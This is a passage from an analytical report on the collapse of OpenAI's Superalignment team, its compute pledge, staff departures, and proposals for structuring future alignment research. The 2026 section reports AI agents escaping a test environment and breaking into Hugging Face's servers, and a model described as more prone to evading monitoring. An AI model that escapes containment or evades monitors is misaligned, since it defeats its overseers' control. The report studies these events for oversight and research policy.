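| Kwon's letter, 31 July 2024 | The computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "A multi-year period" |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

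The pledge's mention of "many teams" and Leike's remarks in 2023 give some support to Kwon and Altman's claim that the compute was never for one team. But OpenAI opened the announcement by introducing the new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", so outsiders naturally connected the two. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, told its newsletter readers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

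The change from superintelligence alignment to safety in general is much harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI said the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on safety. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, the company could have kept its promise while devoting very little compute to superintelligence alignment. Some work belongs in both categories, since a better way to catch a model lying could help with today's models and with later ones, but filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT belongs only to general safety.

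OpenAI was also slow to give this explanation. It would have been an obvious answer to Kahn's report in May, but the company didn't respond to his questions. Kwon's letter to the senators came ten weeks later and included no figures for what each team had received.

In 2026, Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, said the Superalignment team got only around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. That fits only the loosest reading of the pledge, which left most of the compute until the fourth year. On the company-wide reading, OpenAI keeps its promise only if other teams have used the rest of the promised compute on aligning superintelligence, or are still due to use it before July 2027. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the amounts.

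Altman's remarks to *The New Yorker* did little to support OpenAI's account. He said his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### The departures by August 2024

Schulman left for Anthropic in early August 2024, less than three months after taking over. He told colleagues that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to investing in alignment research. His statement is some of the best evidence for the company's account, because he had run the reorganised work and was going to a competitor. But OpenAI had lost three leaders of its alignment research in one summer.

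Other researchers had left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included Collin Burns, a lead author of the weak-to-strong paper, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who later worked on Anthropic's automated researchers. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo said.

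Kokotajlo's count covers more than the Superalignment team. He had already left the company when he gave it, and he said he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. He also told Goldman that some of the team's former members had moved to groups where they could work on similar projects, which supports OpenAI's account. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

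Saunders (2024), a former member of the team, said more bluntly in written testimony to the Senate that September that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time. He had left before the reorganisation, so he had experienced the shortage but not the new arrangement.

"Reorganised" therefore fairly describes what OpenAI did with the staff in May. But by the end of August, many of the people who knew the work best had left. The closest later continuation of the weak-to-strong research was the 2026 experiment with automated researchers at Anthropic.

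### Slowing down in 2026

OpenAI still does a lot of alignment and safety work. In November 2026, the nine newest entries on its *Safety* news page included an explanation of how it detects misaligned models, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and a revised description of how its models should behave. The others covered topics such as misuse, protections for teenagers and the release of particular models. No title referred to aligning systems much smarter than people, but the list is only a rough guide to what OpenAI's researchers work on because they also publish elsewhere.

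The strongest evidence for OpenAI's approach comes from August 2026. In July, the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

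Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI now required such evidence throughout training and was moving safety and alignment experiments to its new, more secure systems first. Its monitoring used extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitored. The resemblance to the 2023 pledge of a fifth of the company's chips is a coincidence, since this figure covers only the computing used to monitor models at work.

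According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time. It had committed in its safety policy to pause once a model reached the critical level, so the decision partly kept an earlier promise. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at the company, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI also endorsed a letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies said the world might need the option to buy time.

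OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. By 9 September it had released Astra. In a letter that day, Senator Blumenthal asked why the company had deployed a model it acknowledged would be harder to monitor and more prone to evading monitoring (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called Astra "our most aligned model yet". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model can behave better in tests and still be harder to monitor.

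The pause shows that alignment work can influence major decisions when it is part of model development. OpenAI delayed its most important training run partly because it wanted better evidence of alignment, and there is no sign that the Superalignment team ever had such influence. But the pause also casts doubt on how well the company had integrated safety before. In 2024 OpenAI said it built safety measures into development "from the outset". In August 2026 it admitted that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. When Stratechery's interviewer pressed Brockman on why OpenAI hadn't tested its security properly before the Hugging Face incident, he said the company had always cared about these matters but had now made "a cultural change in a lot of ways" in bringing them together.

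All this work concerns dangers in models that OpenAI was already building, and the company's account of it is fairly convincing. The account is less convincing for the problem that Leike and Sutskever set out to solve, because there is little public evidence of who took responsibility for that problem after Schulman left.

### Three more researchers fired

In October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported another dispute between OpenAI and its safety staff. The company had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information.

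The three fired researchers disputed their dismissals in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They warned that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

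Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

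If the researchers are right, the case weakens OpenAI's claim that safety works best when it is spread through the company, because people doing that work would risk dismissal whenever it clashed with the company's interests. If OpenAI is right, it dismissed them for an ordinary reason, and the case is irrelevant to how it organises alignment research. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true, because the company has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled.

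## What comparable teams and companies show

OpenAI has closed two other teams that worked on the long-term effects of AI, and neither had a four-year deadline. Leike has continued much the same research at a rival company, and Sutskever has founded a company that sells nothing. Each case shares only some features with the Superalignment team, so comparing them helps separate causes that all affected the team within the same ten months.

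### Two more closures at OpenAI

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company, and the world, could handle increasingly powerful AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. According to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns* (2024), he thought his research would have more impact outside the company, wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done what he came to do. Quartz reported that he also said neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI.

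Brundage's reasons for leaving don't explain why OpenAI closed the team instead of appointing a new head. In the statement NBC DFW quoted, the company praised his plans and did not mention the closure.

OpenAI dealt with the staff much as it had in May. The economic researchers went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest were to be "distributed among other teams", Brundage wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). But Rosie Campbell, who was on the team, left. She testified in Musk's lawsuit that staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI but that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, according to Piedmont Exedra.

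Brundage arranged for some projects to go to Mission Alignment, a team that was then a month old. Altman had announced it on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader, and it lasted about 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the closure to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, calling the change routine and saying people would do similar work in other groups. It did not specify which groups, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*.

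Despite its name, Mission Alignment is the weaker comparison. Data Phoenix described the team's job as explaining OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and keeping the company's internal operations consistent with it. Ropek quoted a more technical description from OpenAI, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Either way, seven people with such a broad job could not replace the roughly 25 researchers still on the Superalignment team when it closed.

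All three teams were at OpenAI under the same chief executive, and all closed after the board crisis. But the two later teams had no plan to automate alignment research, and they probably needed few chips, since they mostly worked on policy and communication. OpenAI was evidently willing to close a team without an ambitious deadline, a disputed research plan or a large demand for compute. Those three factors could still have contributed to the end of Superalignment, because the closures may have had different causes.

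The later closures are also hard to explain as revenge for the attempt to remove Altman. He announced the creation of Mission Alignment himself, ten months after his return, and nothing public connects either team to the firing. Brundage left, as Leike had, but Achiam stayed at the company, so OpenAI did not close teams only after losing their leaders.

Two explanations fit all three closures. OpenAI may have valued long-term work less as its products grew, or it may have preferred to spread that work across the company. Fortune reported some evidence of commercial pressure. Its sources said that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, and that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. But rushed testing of a product is a different problem from neglect of long-term research. Closing AGI Readiness,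 a small policy team, would also have freed very few chips, so any commercial motive must have been something else, perhaps that managers saw little value in its advice.

It would help to know how often OpenAI closes teams unrelated to safety. A fast-growing company may reorganise everything every year or two, and if OpenAI does, three closures in 21 months would be weak evidence of its attitude to long-term risks.

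### The same research at Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic the month he left OpenAI. He writes on his web page that he co-leads its Alignment Science team, which is researching how to align an automated alignment researcher. The team also works on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation, so its research covers the central parts of the 2023 plan. The only other topic he lists is making models harder to trick into breaking their rules.

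Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers appeared in April and August 2026. By then the research had continued there for more than two years, over twice as long as the Superalignment team existed.

Anthropic is a good comparison because it also sells AI models and needs chips to train and run them. Leike kept the same plan there, working with at least one former OpenAI colleague, Jan Hendrik Kirchner. If selling AI inevitably deprived this kind of research of resources, Anthropic's team should have run into the same trouble. The objections to the plan also apply equally at both companies, and they have not led Anthropic to abandon it, though that doesn't prove the plan will succeed.

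An important difference is how close the researchers are to the company's products. The Superalignment team left the alignment of current models to other groups at OpenAI. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike discusses Anthropic's work on aligning both current models and superintelligence. To stop Claude from misbehaving as an agent, for instance, Anthropic's researchers created example answers, new tasks for reinforcement learning and data for the models that score its behaviour. Anthropic sells the improved models, so a manager who doubted that anyone could align a superintelligence would still have a reason to fund alignment research.

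OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted alignment research and model development to be connected this closely. Anthropic managed this while keeping a named team whose leaders were responsible for the long-term problem. OpenAI therefore didn't have to close the Superalignment team to get the benefits it described, though it might have had to change what the team did.

It is much less clear how well Anthropic supplies the team. Leike has given no figure for its compute, as an amount or a share of the company's total. The closest figure in his essay comes from an informal poll taken around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in which managers of alignment research said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. This shows how much they valued the tools, but not whether they had enough chips for experiments.

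The essay contains no complaint about resources, but this is weak evidence that the team has enough, because employees have reasons to be discreet. Leike did not publicly complain about OpenAI until he had resigned.

Timing may also have helped the team survive at Anthropic. By the end of 2025, AI was far more useful to alignment researchers than in 2023, so investing in automating their work was much easier to defend. Anthropic also presents itself as devoted to AI safety, so closing such a team would probably embarrass it more than it would OpenAI.

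The comparison therefore suggests that something particular to OpenAI ended the effort there, but it can't show what, because Anthropic had different managers with different priorities and no board crisis like OpenAI's. Anthropic also never promised the team a fifth of its chips, so Leike had no public commitment there to compare his budget with.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". On its website, SSI describes its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" and lists a single future product, a safe superintelligence.

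This design suggests that Sutskever thought product cycles got in the way of such research. But he has not said publicly that they ended the Superalignment team, and SSI has a different goal from the team he led. It is trying to build a superintelligence itself, and plans to advance AI capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Its investors are paying for a technology that could be very valuable as well as for safety research, so their support is poor evidence that anyone would fund alignment research alone on this scale.

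Safe Superintelligence has raised money easily. It announced $1 billion in funding in September 2024, and within its first year it had raised over $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to CTech. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

Safe Superintelligence found it harder to keep its leaders. Gross, the first chief executive, left on 29 June 2025 and went to Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. In a message to staff and investors, published in the company's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever said it was flattered by the interest in buying it but would rather finish its work. He added that it had the staff and chips it needed, and that "we know what to do".

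A year later, on 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and would give it access to its new Vera Rubin systems, increasing SSI's compute about tenfold. Until then SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". NVIDIA made the deal after getting a rare look at that research, but it is not an independent judge of it because it sells the chips SSI will use.

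People outside SSI have little to judge it by. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) found that by 14 November 2026 SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its 29 months. It estimated a 5% chance that SSI would release any of these before the end of the year. By comparison, the Superalignment team published its first major paper within six months. Sutskever has said that SSI's research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", but outsiders can't tell from this whether the research has made AI any safer.

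SSI may not have escaped commercial pressure entirely. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. This report should be treated with some caution, because the same article repeated an investor's prediction that SSI would launch its first model within days, and no launch followed. But SSI still has to pay for chips, and without customers it depends on its investors' patience, much as the Superalignment team depended on its managers'. FutureSearch thought SSI had raised enough money to resist such pressure for a long time.

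SSI and the Superalignment team shared a prominent leader, Sutskever, and both needed a lot of compute for work that would earn nothing for years. At SSI, Sutskever runs the company and is in charge of getting the resources himself, and no existing product competes with his research for chips. SSI's growing supply of compute fits equally well with the view that products deprived the Superalignment team of compute and the view that the team suffered from losing Sutskever. Because both conditions changed at once, we can't tell from SSI which mattered more.

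### What each explanation predicts

The table compares what the explanations predict about five events. "Yes" means an explanation gives a reason to expect the event, "no" means it gives a reason to expect the opposite, and a dash means it predicts neither. A tick marks a prediction that fits what happened, and a cross one that doesn't. "Reorganisation" is OpenAI's own explanation.

| Event | Deadline | Research plan | Commercial priorities | Board crisis | Reorganisation | Did it happen? |
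|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team was short of compute before November 2023 | Yes ✓ | – | Yes ✓ | No ✗ | – | Probably, but sources disagree |
| The shortage got worse after November 2023 | – | – | – | Yes ✓ | – | Probably, according to five sources |
| OpenAI closed long-term teams that had no deadline | No ✗ | – | Yes ✓ | – | Yes ✓ | Yes, in 2024 and 2026 |
| The research plan survived at another AI company | Yes ✓ | No ✗ | No ✗ | Yes ✓ | – | Yes, at Anthropic |
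| OpenAI met another dated research goal | No ✗ | – | Yes ✓ | – | – | Yes, in September 2026 |

Counting the ticks would be misleading, because some predictions are much stronger than others. The deadline explanation gets a tick for the early chip shortage only because a distant deadline let managers put off providing chips. The commercial explanation predicts the success of OpenAI's research intern because the company had a strong interest in automating its own research.

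The cross for the research plan concerns only the closure, not whether the plan would have worked.

The cross for commercial priorities depends on how broadly one states that explanation. Anthropic is a counterexample to the claim that any company that sells AI will give too few resources to long-term alignment research, but its record doesn't contradict the narrower claim that OpenAI's managers put products first. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it needs evidence from inside OpenAI, such as a list of approved and refused chip requests, which nobody has published.

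The board crisis is the best explanation in the table for why the compute shortage got worse that winter. It does not explain why the shortage began before the crisis, or why OpenAI went on closing teams that had no known connection to it. Commercial priorities could explain both, but not why the shortage got worse when it did, unless demand for OpenAI's products also rose sharply then. OpenAI's preference for spreading researchers out fits the closures but does little to explain the refusals of compute.

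### Limits of the comparisons

Nobody made these predictions in advance. Once something has happened, it is easy to decide that an explanation would have predicted it, and someone who favoured a different explanation might fill in several cells differently. There are also very few cases, and three of the closures, including Superalignment's, were at OpenAI.

Google DeepMind would be a useful addition because it also combines alignment research with a large commercial business. Leike co-wrote a paper there in 2018 on aligning AI agents, years before OpenAI set up the Superalignment team. But a fair comparison would need figures for how much compute DeepMind's alignment researchers received and how that changed as Google released more AI products. Google does not publish those figures.

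Researchers who thought OpenAI gave alignment too little support were more likely to leave, and some of them went to Anthropic, presumably because they expected more support there. Because OpenAI lost experienced alignment researchers as Anthropic gained them, some of the difference between the two companies since 2024 may be a result of the Superalignment team's collapse. That makes the difference less useful as evidence of what caused the collapse.

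The explanations can also be true together. Suppose that OpenAI's products and larger models left few chips for other research, and that only Sutskever had enough influence to get exceptions for his team. The team might then have survived either the competition for chips or the loss of Sutskever alone. In that case both causes were necessary, and it would make no sense to divide the blame between them by percentage. The experiences of Anthropic and SSI are consistent with this, since neither company is known to have had both heavy commercial demand for chips and the loss of its alignment team's main sponsor. But they differ from OpenAI in too many other ways to confirm it.

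## What each explanation implies for future research organisations

Anyone who sets up a similar team now has to choose a design without knowing for certain what ended Superalignment. Each explanation calls for different precautions, and every precaution means giving up some money, speed or access to the best models.

### Shorter stages

If the four-year deadline is why Superalignment ended, a new team should work in stages of six months or a year. Before each stage, the team and its funder should agree on what counts as a pass or a fail, and on how many people and chips the team gets for the next stage if it passes. The funder then can't keep delaying those resources, and nobody has to wait two years to learn whether the research is working.

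Short research stages reveal problems sooner, but they also make it easier to give up too early. Suppose the Superalignment team had agreed in July 2023 that, by the end of the year, weak-to-strong training should close half the performance gap in predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. The team would have missed that target, because the training usually closed about 10% of the gap. A strict funder might then have dropped a line of research that Anthropic's automated researchers took much further in 2026.

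Focused research organisations (FROs) are the best-known attempt to do research within a fixed term. An FRO is a non-profit start-up that builds one tool, dataset or method that a whole scientific field needs. Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches FROs, and describe what they learned from running it in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025). They looked for projects that needed 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years. Superalignment was about the same size and was planned to last for a similar time.

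An FRO plans from the start for what happens when its time is up. It can pass its work to a foundation, a government or a company, or it can close. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, who proposed the model in 2020, originally suggested five years of funding up front, according to an interview with them in FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank.)

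Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders since 2021 and launched almost a dozen FROs, according to its *About us* page. Marblestone told FAS that FROs had already made the large-scale study of proteins 27 times more cost-effective and that a few had become new non-profits. The US National Science Foundation has announced a programme of up to $1 billion for independent labs, including ones like FROs.

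Lean FRO started 20 days after Superalignment. Its *Mission* (2023) announced a five-year effort to improve Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Charitable donors fund the effort, so it doesn't compete with anyone's products for resources, and it is still running. But Leonardo de Moura had created Lean in 2013, according to Lean FRO's *About*, so Lean FRO was improving a tool that already worked, whereas the Superalignment team was looking for a method that might not exist.

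Forest Neurotech, another FRO from 2023, shows how such an organisation can end up in commercial hands. It set out to observe and influence activity across the whole brain with ultrasound, and planned to share its tools with scientists and doctors, according to Convergent Research's *Forest Neurotech*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of its internal projects grew into a company called Merge Labs. Sam Altman co-founded the company in a personal capacity, and OpenAI has invested in it, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*. This may be the quickest way to get a medical device to patients, but a similar outcome would partly defeat the purpose of an alignment team that had become independent to escape commercial pressure.

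Most of this record comes from people who run or promote FROs, and nobody has shown what the same money would have achieved in universities or companies. Rodriques himself told FAS that the model was "still an experiment".

Marblestone and Gamick first copied DARPA, the American military's research agency, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts. They found that nobody could forecast the right milestones years ahead. Their focused research organisations now have a fixed overall aim, intermediate goals that can change, and near-term goals that the team revises several times a year. They also set "go/no-go" points, at which a team tests the project's premise and may abandon the project.

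Convergent also tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start, because raising money halfway through is hard. So the people with the most experience of this model have generally moved away from making teams earn their budget in rigid stages. But they are looking for ways to start projects with just enough money to test the hardest questions first, and an alignment team could do the same.

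Superalignment as a whole would have been a poor candidate for an FRO. Marblestone advises founders to say exactly what they will build rather than propose solving "a general area". Parts of the work would fit much better. For example, an FRO could build a public collection of deliberately misaligned models for testing detection methods, or a large set of research papers with planted errors. Convergent says it is investigating what FROs could do about controlling AI systems.

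### Several approaches and outside judges

If the research plan was unsound, a new organisation shouldn't depend on a single plan. It could divide its people and chips between several approaches and write down at the start what result would count against each one. For the main methods in the Superalignment plan, the tests might be these:

- **Generalisation:** researchers train a model on easy tasks and keep back the correct answers to some hard ones. The method is in trouble if the model's results on the hard tasks don't improve as researchers use more capable models.
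- **Scalable oversight:** reviewers look for errors that somebody has planted in research papers. The method is in trouble if reviewers with an AI assistant miss as many errors as reviewers without one.
- **Auditing:** one group trains some models to misbehave secretly, and another group tries to pick them out. The method is in trouble if the misbehaving models regularly pass.

Written tests like these make it harder for researchers to keep defending a method that has plainly failed. They do less to prevent what most worries Bowkis and colleagues, which is that researchers find a method that passes every test but is still wrong. All three tests use problems that people already know how to mark, so a method could pass them and then fail on work that nobody can mark.

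Outside judges would help because their careers don't depend on the result. The organisation could give them its data as well as its conclusions, and publish their disagreements. This would remove the conflict of interest, but the judges might still have the same blind spots because they are human too.

Choosing the approaches is another of these hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Approaches that look varied can still rest on one assumption. All three in the list, for instance, rely on models behaving in real use much as they do in tests. If that assumption is wrong, all three could fail together.

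Splitting a team of 25 into three groups would also leave only about eight people in each, and a group running an experiment that needs most of the chips would hold up the other two. Too many judges can also make a project less ambitious. Marblestone warned that ambitious projects "should not be designed by committee", although Convergent had outside experts review all of its FROs. The organisation could reasonably compromise by choosing its own projects and letting outsiders judge the results.

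### Compute that the company has to account for

If the effort ended because commercial priorities deprived the team of compute, a future company should make it hard to take compute away unnoticed. It should state its pledge in measurable units, reserve the chips so that no other team can use them without the alignment team's agreement, and publish how much compute the team received. These measures would not stop a company from putting products first, but they would make that choice public.

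Reserved chips can sit idle. If OpenAI had reserved a fifth of its chips for Leike's team in the summer of 2023, they would probably have gone to waste until the team was ready to use them. The team could lend unused chips to others and have the loan recorded, but managers might then point to the loans as proof that it didn't need so many.

Outside funding would avoid competition with the developer's products altogether, but the sums are much smaller. Convergent's $400 million covers about a dozen organisations over several years. A single FRO with $50 million couldn't train a leading model. Safe Superintelligence has raised far more, but from investors who expect a return.

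Useful alignment research can still be cheap. The 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods cost about $18,000. An outside organisation could afford hundreds of such experiments, and would have to wait for a company's chips only for the largest experiments.

### More than one sponsor

If the board crisis ended the team, its mistake was to depend on Sutskever. A new team needs at least two senior sponsors who are unlikely to lose their influence on the same day. An executive who trains the company's main models and an independent director would be a safer pair than two directors who vote together, because a single boardroom defeat can remove both allies.

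The team also needs a rule for when a leader is absent. During Sutskever's long absence, nobody took over his part in winning compute. The company could agree in advance that a named deputy will take a leader's place in budget meetings after 30 days of absence, and that it won't cut the team's compute until a permanent successor starts.

Convergent is a sponsor that is an organisation instead of a person. It sits on its FROs' boards, deals with their funders, and helps them through leadership changes. A company's alignment team could have a similar outside partner, though the company would have to trust that partner with confidential plans.

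These protections make it harder to remove a bad leader or close a project that should end. They should expire or come up for review, perhaps at the same points when the organisation decides whether to continue the research.

Staff also need to be able to say when something is going wrong. OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 banned former staff from criticising the company, and those who broke the ban could lose their shares. Kahn reported that they could also lose their shares for admitting that the ban existed, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose theirs.

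After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and that former employees could come to him to have their agreements changed. That is an awkward request to make of a chief executive you want to criticise. Later that week, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban.

A promise like that can be reversed, so a new organisation should put the right to criticise into its employment contracts, with exceptions for security secrets and personal data. It should also say in writing what researchers may tell outside evaluators. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026 disagree about this kind of communication.

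California has since limited such agreements through SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), which bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to act. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and pass the reports to directors every quarter.

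The protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include a researcher studying systems that don't exist yet. A complaint about missing chips would rarely describe a specific and substantial danger. The provision also doesn't cover talking to the press, so it would not have helped Kahn's sources.

### The July 2023 pledge, rewritten

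The table shows a version of OpenAI's 2023 promise that an outsider could have checked after three months. It uses the most generous reading of the promise, an average of a fifth of the July 2023 total each year.

| Element | Pledge of July 2023 | Rewritten pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Compute" | Chip-hours, with each type of chip converted to one standard chip by its speed on a fixed training job |
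| Baseline | What OpenAI had "secured to date" | All chips running or on firm order on 5 July 2023, counted once by an outside auditor |
| Schedule | "Over the next four years" | At least 5% of the baseline in each quarter of the first year, 15% in the second year and 30% in the third and fourth |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | The same, with a public list of projects; product safety and filtering of abuse don't count |
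| Reporting | None | The auditor publishes the share delivered, the share used and the requests refused within 30 days of each quarter's end |
| Remedy | None | The company delivers the missing hours plus a quarter more in the next quarter, before other research teams get extra chips |

The yearly shares average 20%. They start low because the team had to recruit and some of the chips had not arrived. If OpenAI meant 5% a year, it could divide every figure in the schedule by four, which would make the promise much smaller but just as easy to check.

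Suppose the baseline was 20,000 standard chips, an invented number. The first quarter, from 5 July to 4 October 2023, had 92 days, or 2,208 hours, so the baseline could supply about 44.2 million chip-hours. 5% of that is about 2.2 million chip-hours, the same as 1,000 chips running day and night.

If the auditor found that the team had received 1.5 million hours, the published figure would be 3.4% against a promised 5%, which would not reveal the size of OpenAI's fleet. The company would be about 708,000 hours short, so it would owe the team 885,000 extra hours in the next quarter. It would owe chip time rather than cash because cash might not buy any when chips are scarce.

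Converting the hours to those of a standard chip stops the company from meeting its target with old hardware. The company would also need to deliver some of the hours in large blocks, since training a big model takes many chips at the same time. The auditor should publish the share of requests granted to the alignment team beside the share granted to other research teams, to show whether managers were turning down every team or this one in particular.

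The first audit would have appeared by 3 November 2023, two weeks before the board fired Altman, and two more would have followed by early May, before Leike resigned. The audits would have shown whether the compute shortage began before or after the crisis, a point on which Kahn's sources disagreed. If *The New Yorker* was right that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, they would also have shown a shortfall, unless the company's total compute had already grown to at least two and a half times the baseline.

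Researchers could still game these rules, for example by running pointless experiments to use up their hours. A company could also break them and accept the embarrassment. To prevent that, the pledge would have to be a contract with an outside organisation, such as a charity or university, that could sue to enforce it.

### What three state laws cover

A government could in principle enforce such a pledge. Three American states have passed laws about the most advanced AI models, but none requires companies to fund safety research or disclose how much compute it receives.

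| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
| Largest fine for breaking its own framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
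| Minimum or published research compute | No | No | No |

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the audits start a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

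All three laws are about the dangers of particular models. Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written procedure for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company could meet these requirements without anyone working on how to align a superintelligence.

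A research pledge could come under these laws if a company included it in its framework. The attorney general could then seek a fine if the company broke the pledge, and in Illinois the auditor would have to review it. But the company could drop the pledge by publishing a revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. Even the largest fine would be small compared with the cost of a fifth of a leading developer's chips.

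The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A false claim to be meeting a compute pledge might count, but only if a court treated long-term research as part of managing that risk. The laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and almost any interpretation of a promise as vague as the one from 2023 could qualify.

New York has the most room to go further without a new law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office that enforces it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps ask large developers to report how much compute they devote to safety research, but it probably couldn't make them devote any.

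Illinois comes closest to addressing the problem of the missing sponsor. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, required auditors to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed law lists only internal controls and governance as subjects of the audit. Under either version, an auditor could notice that the person in charge of safety had no influence over the framework's procedures, but the audit would not cover that person's influence over anything else.

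California might also help researchers outside the companies. SB 53 calls for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to chips. That part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it, and chips alone wouldn't let outside researchers study a company's unreleased models.

### Where the lessons conflict

Independence protects a team from product managers, but it also cuts the team off from the models it most needs to study. Salib made this point about OpenAI in 2024, calling its systems "crucial objects of study for safety work". For example, an outside group could have afforded Anthropic's main weak-to-strong experiment, but the follow-up test required training Claude Sonnet 4, which only Anthropic can readily allow.

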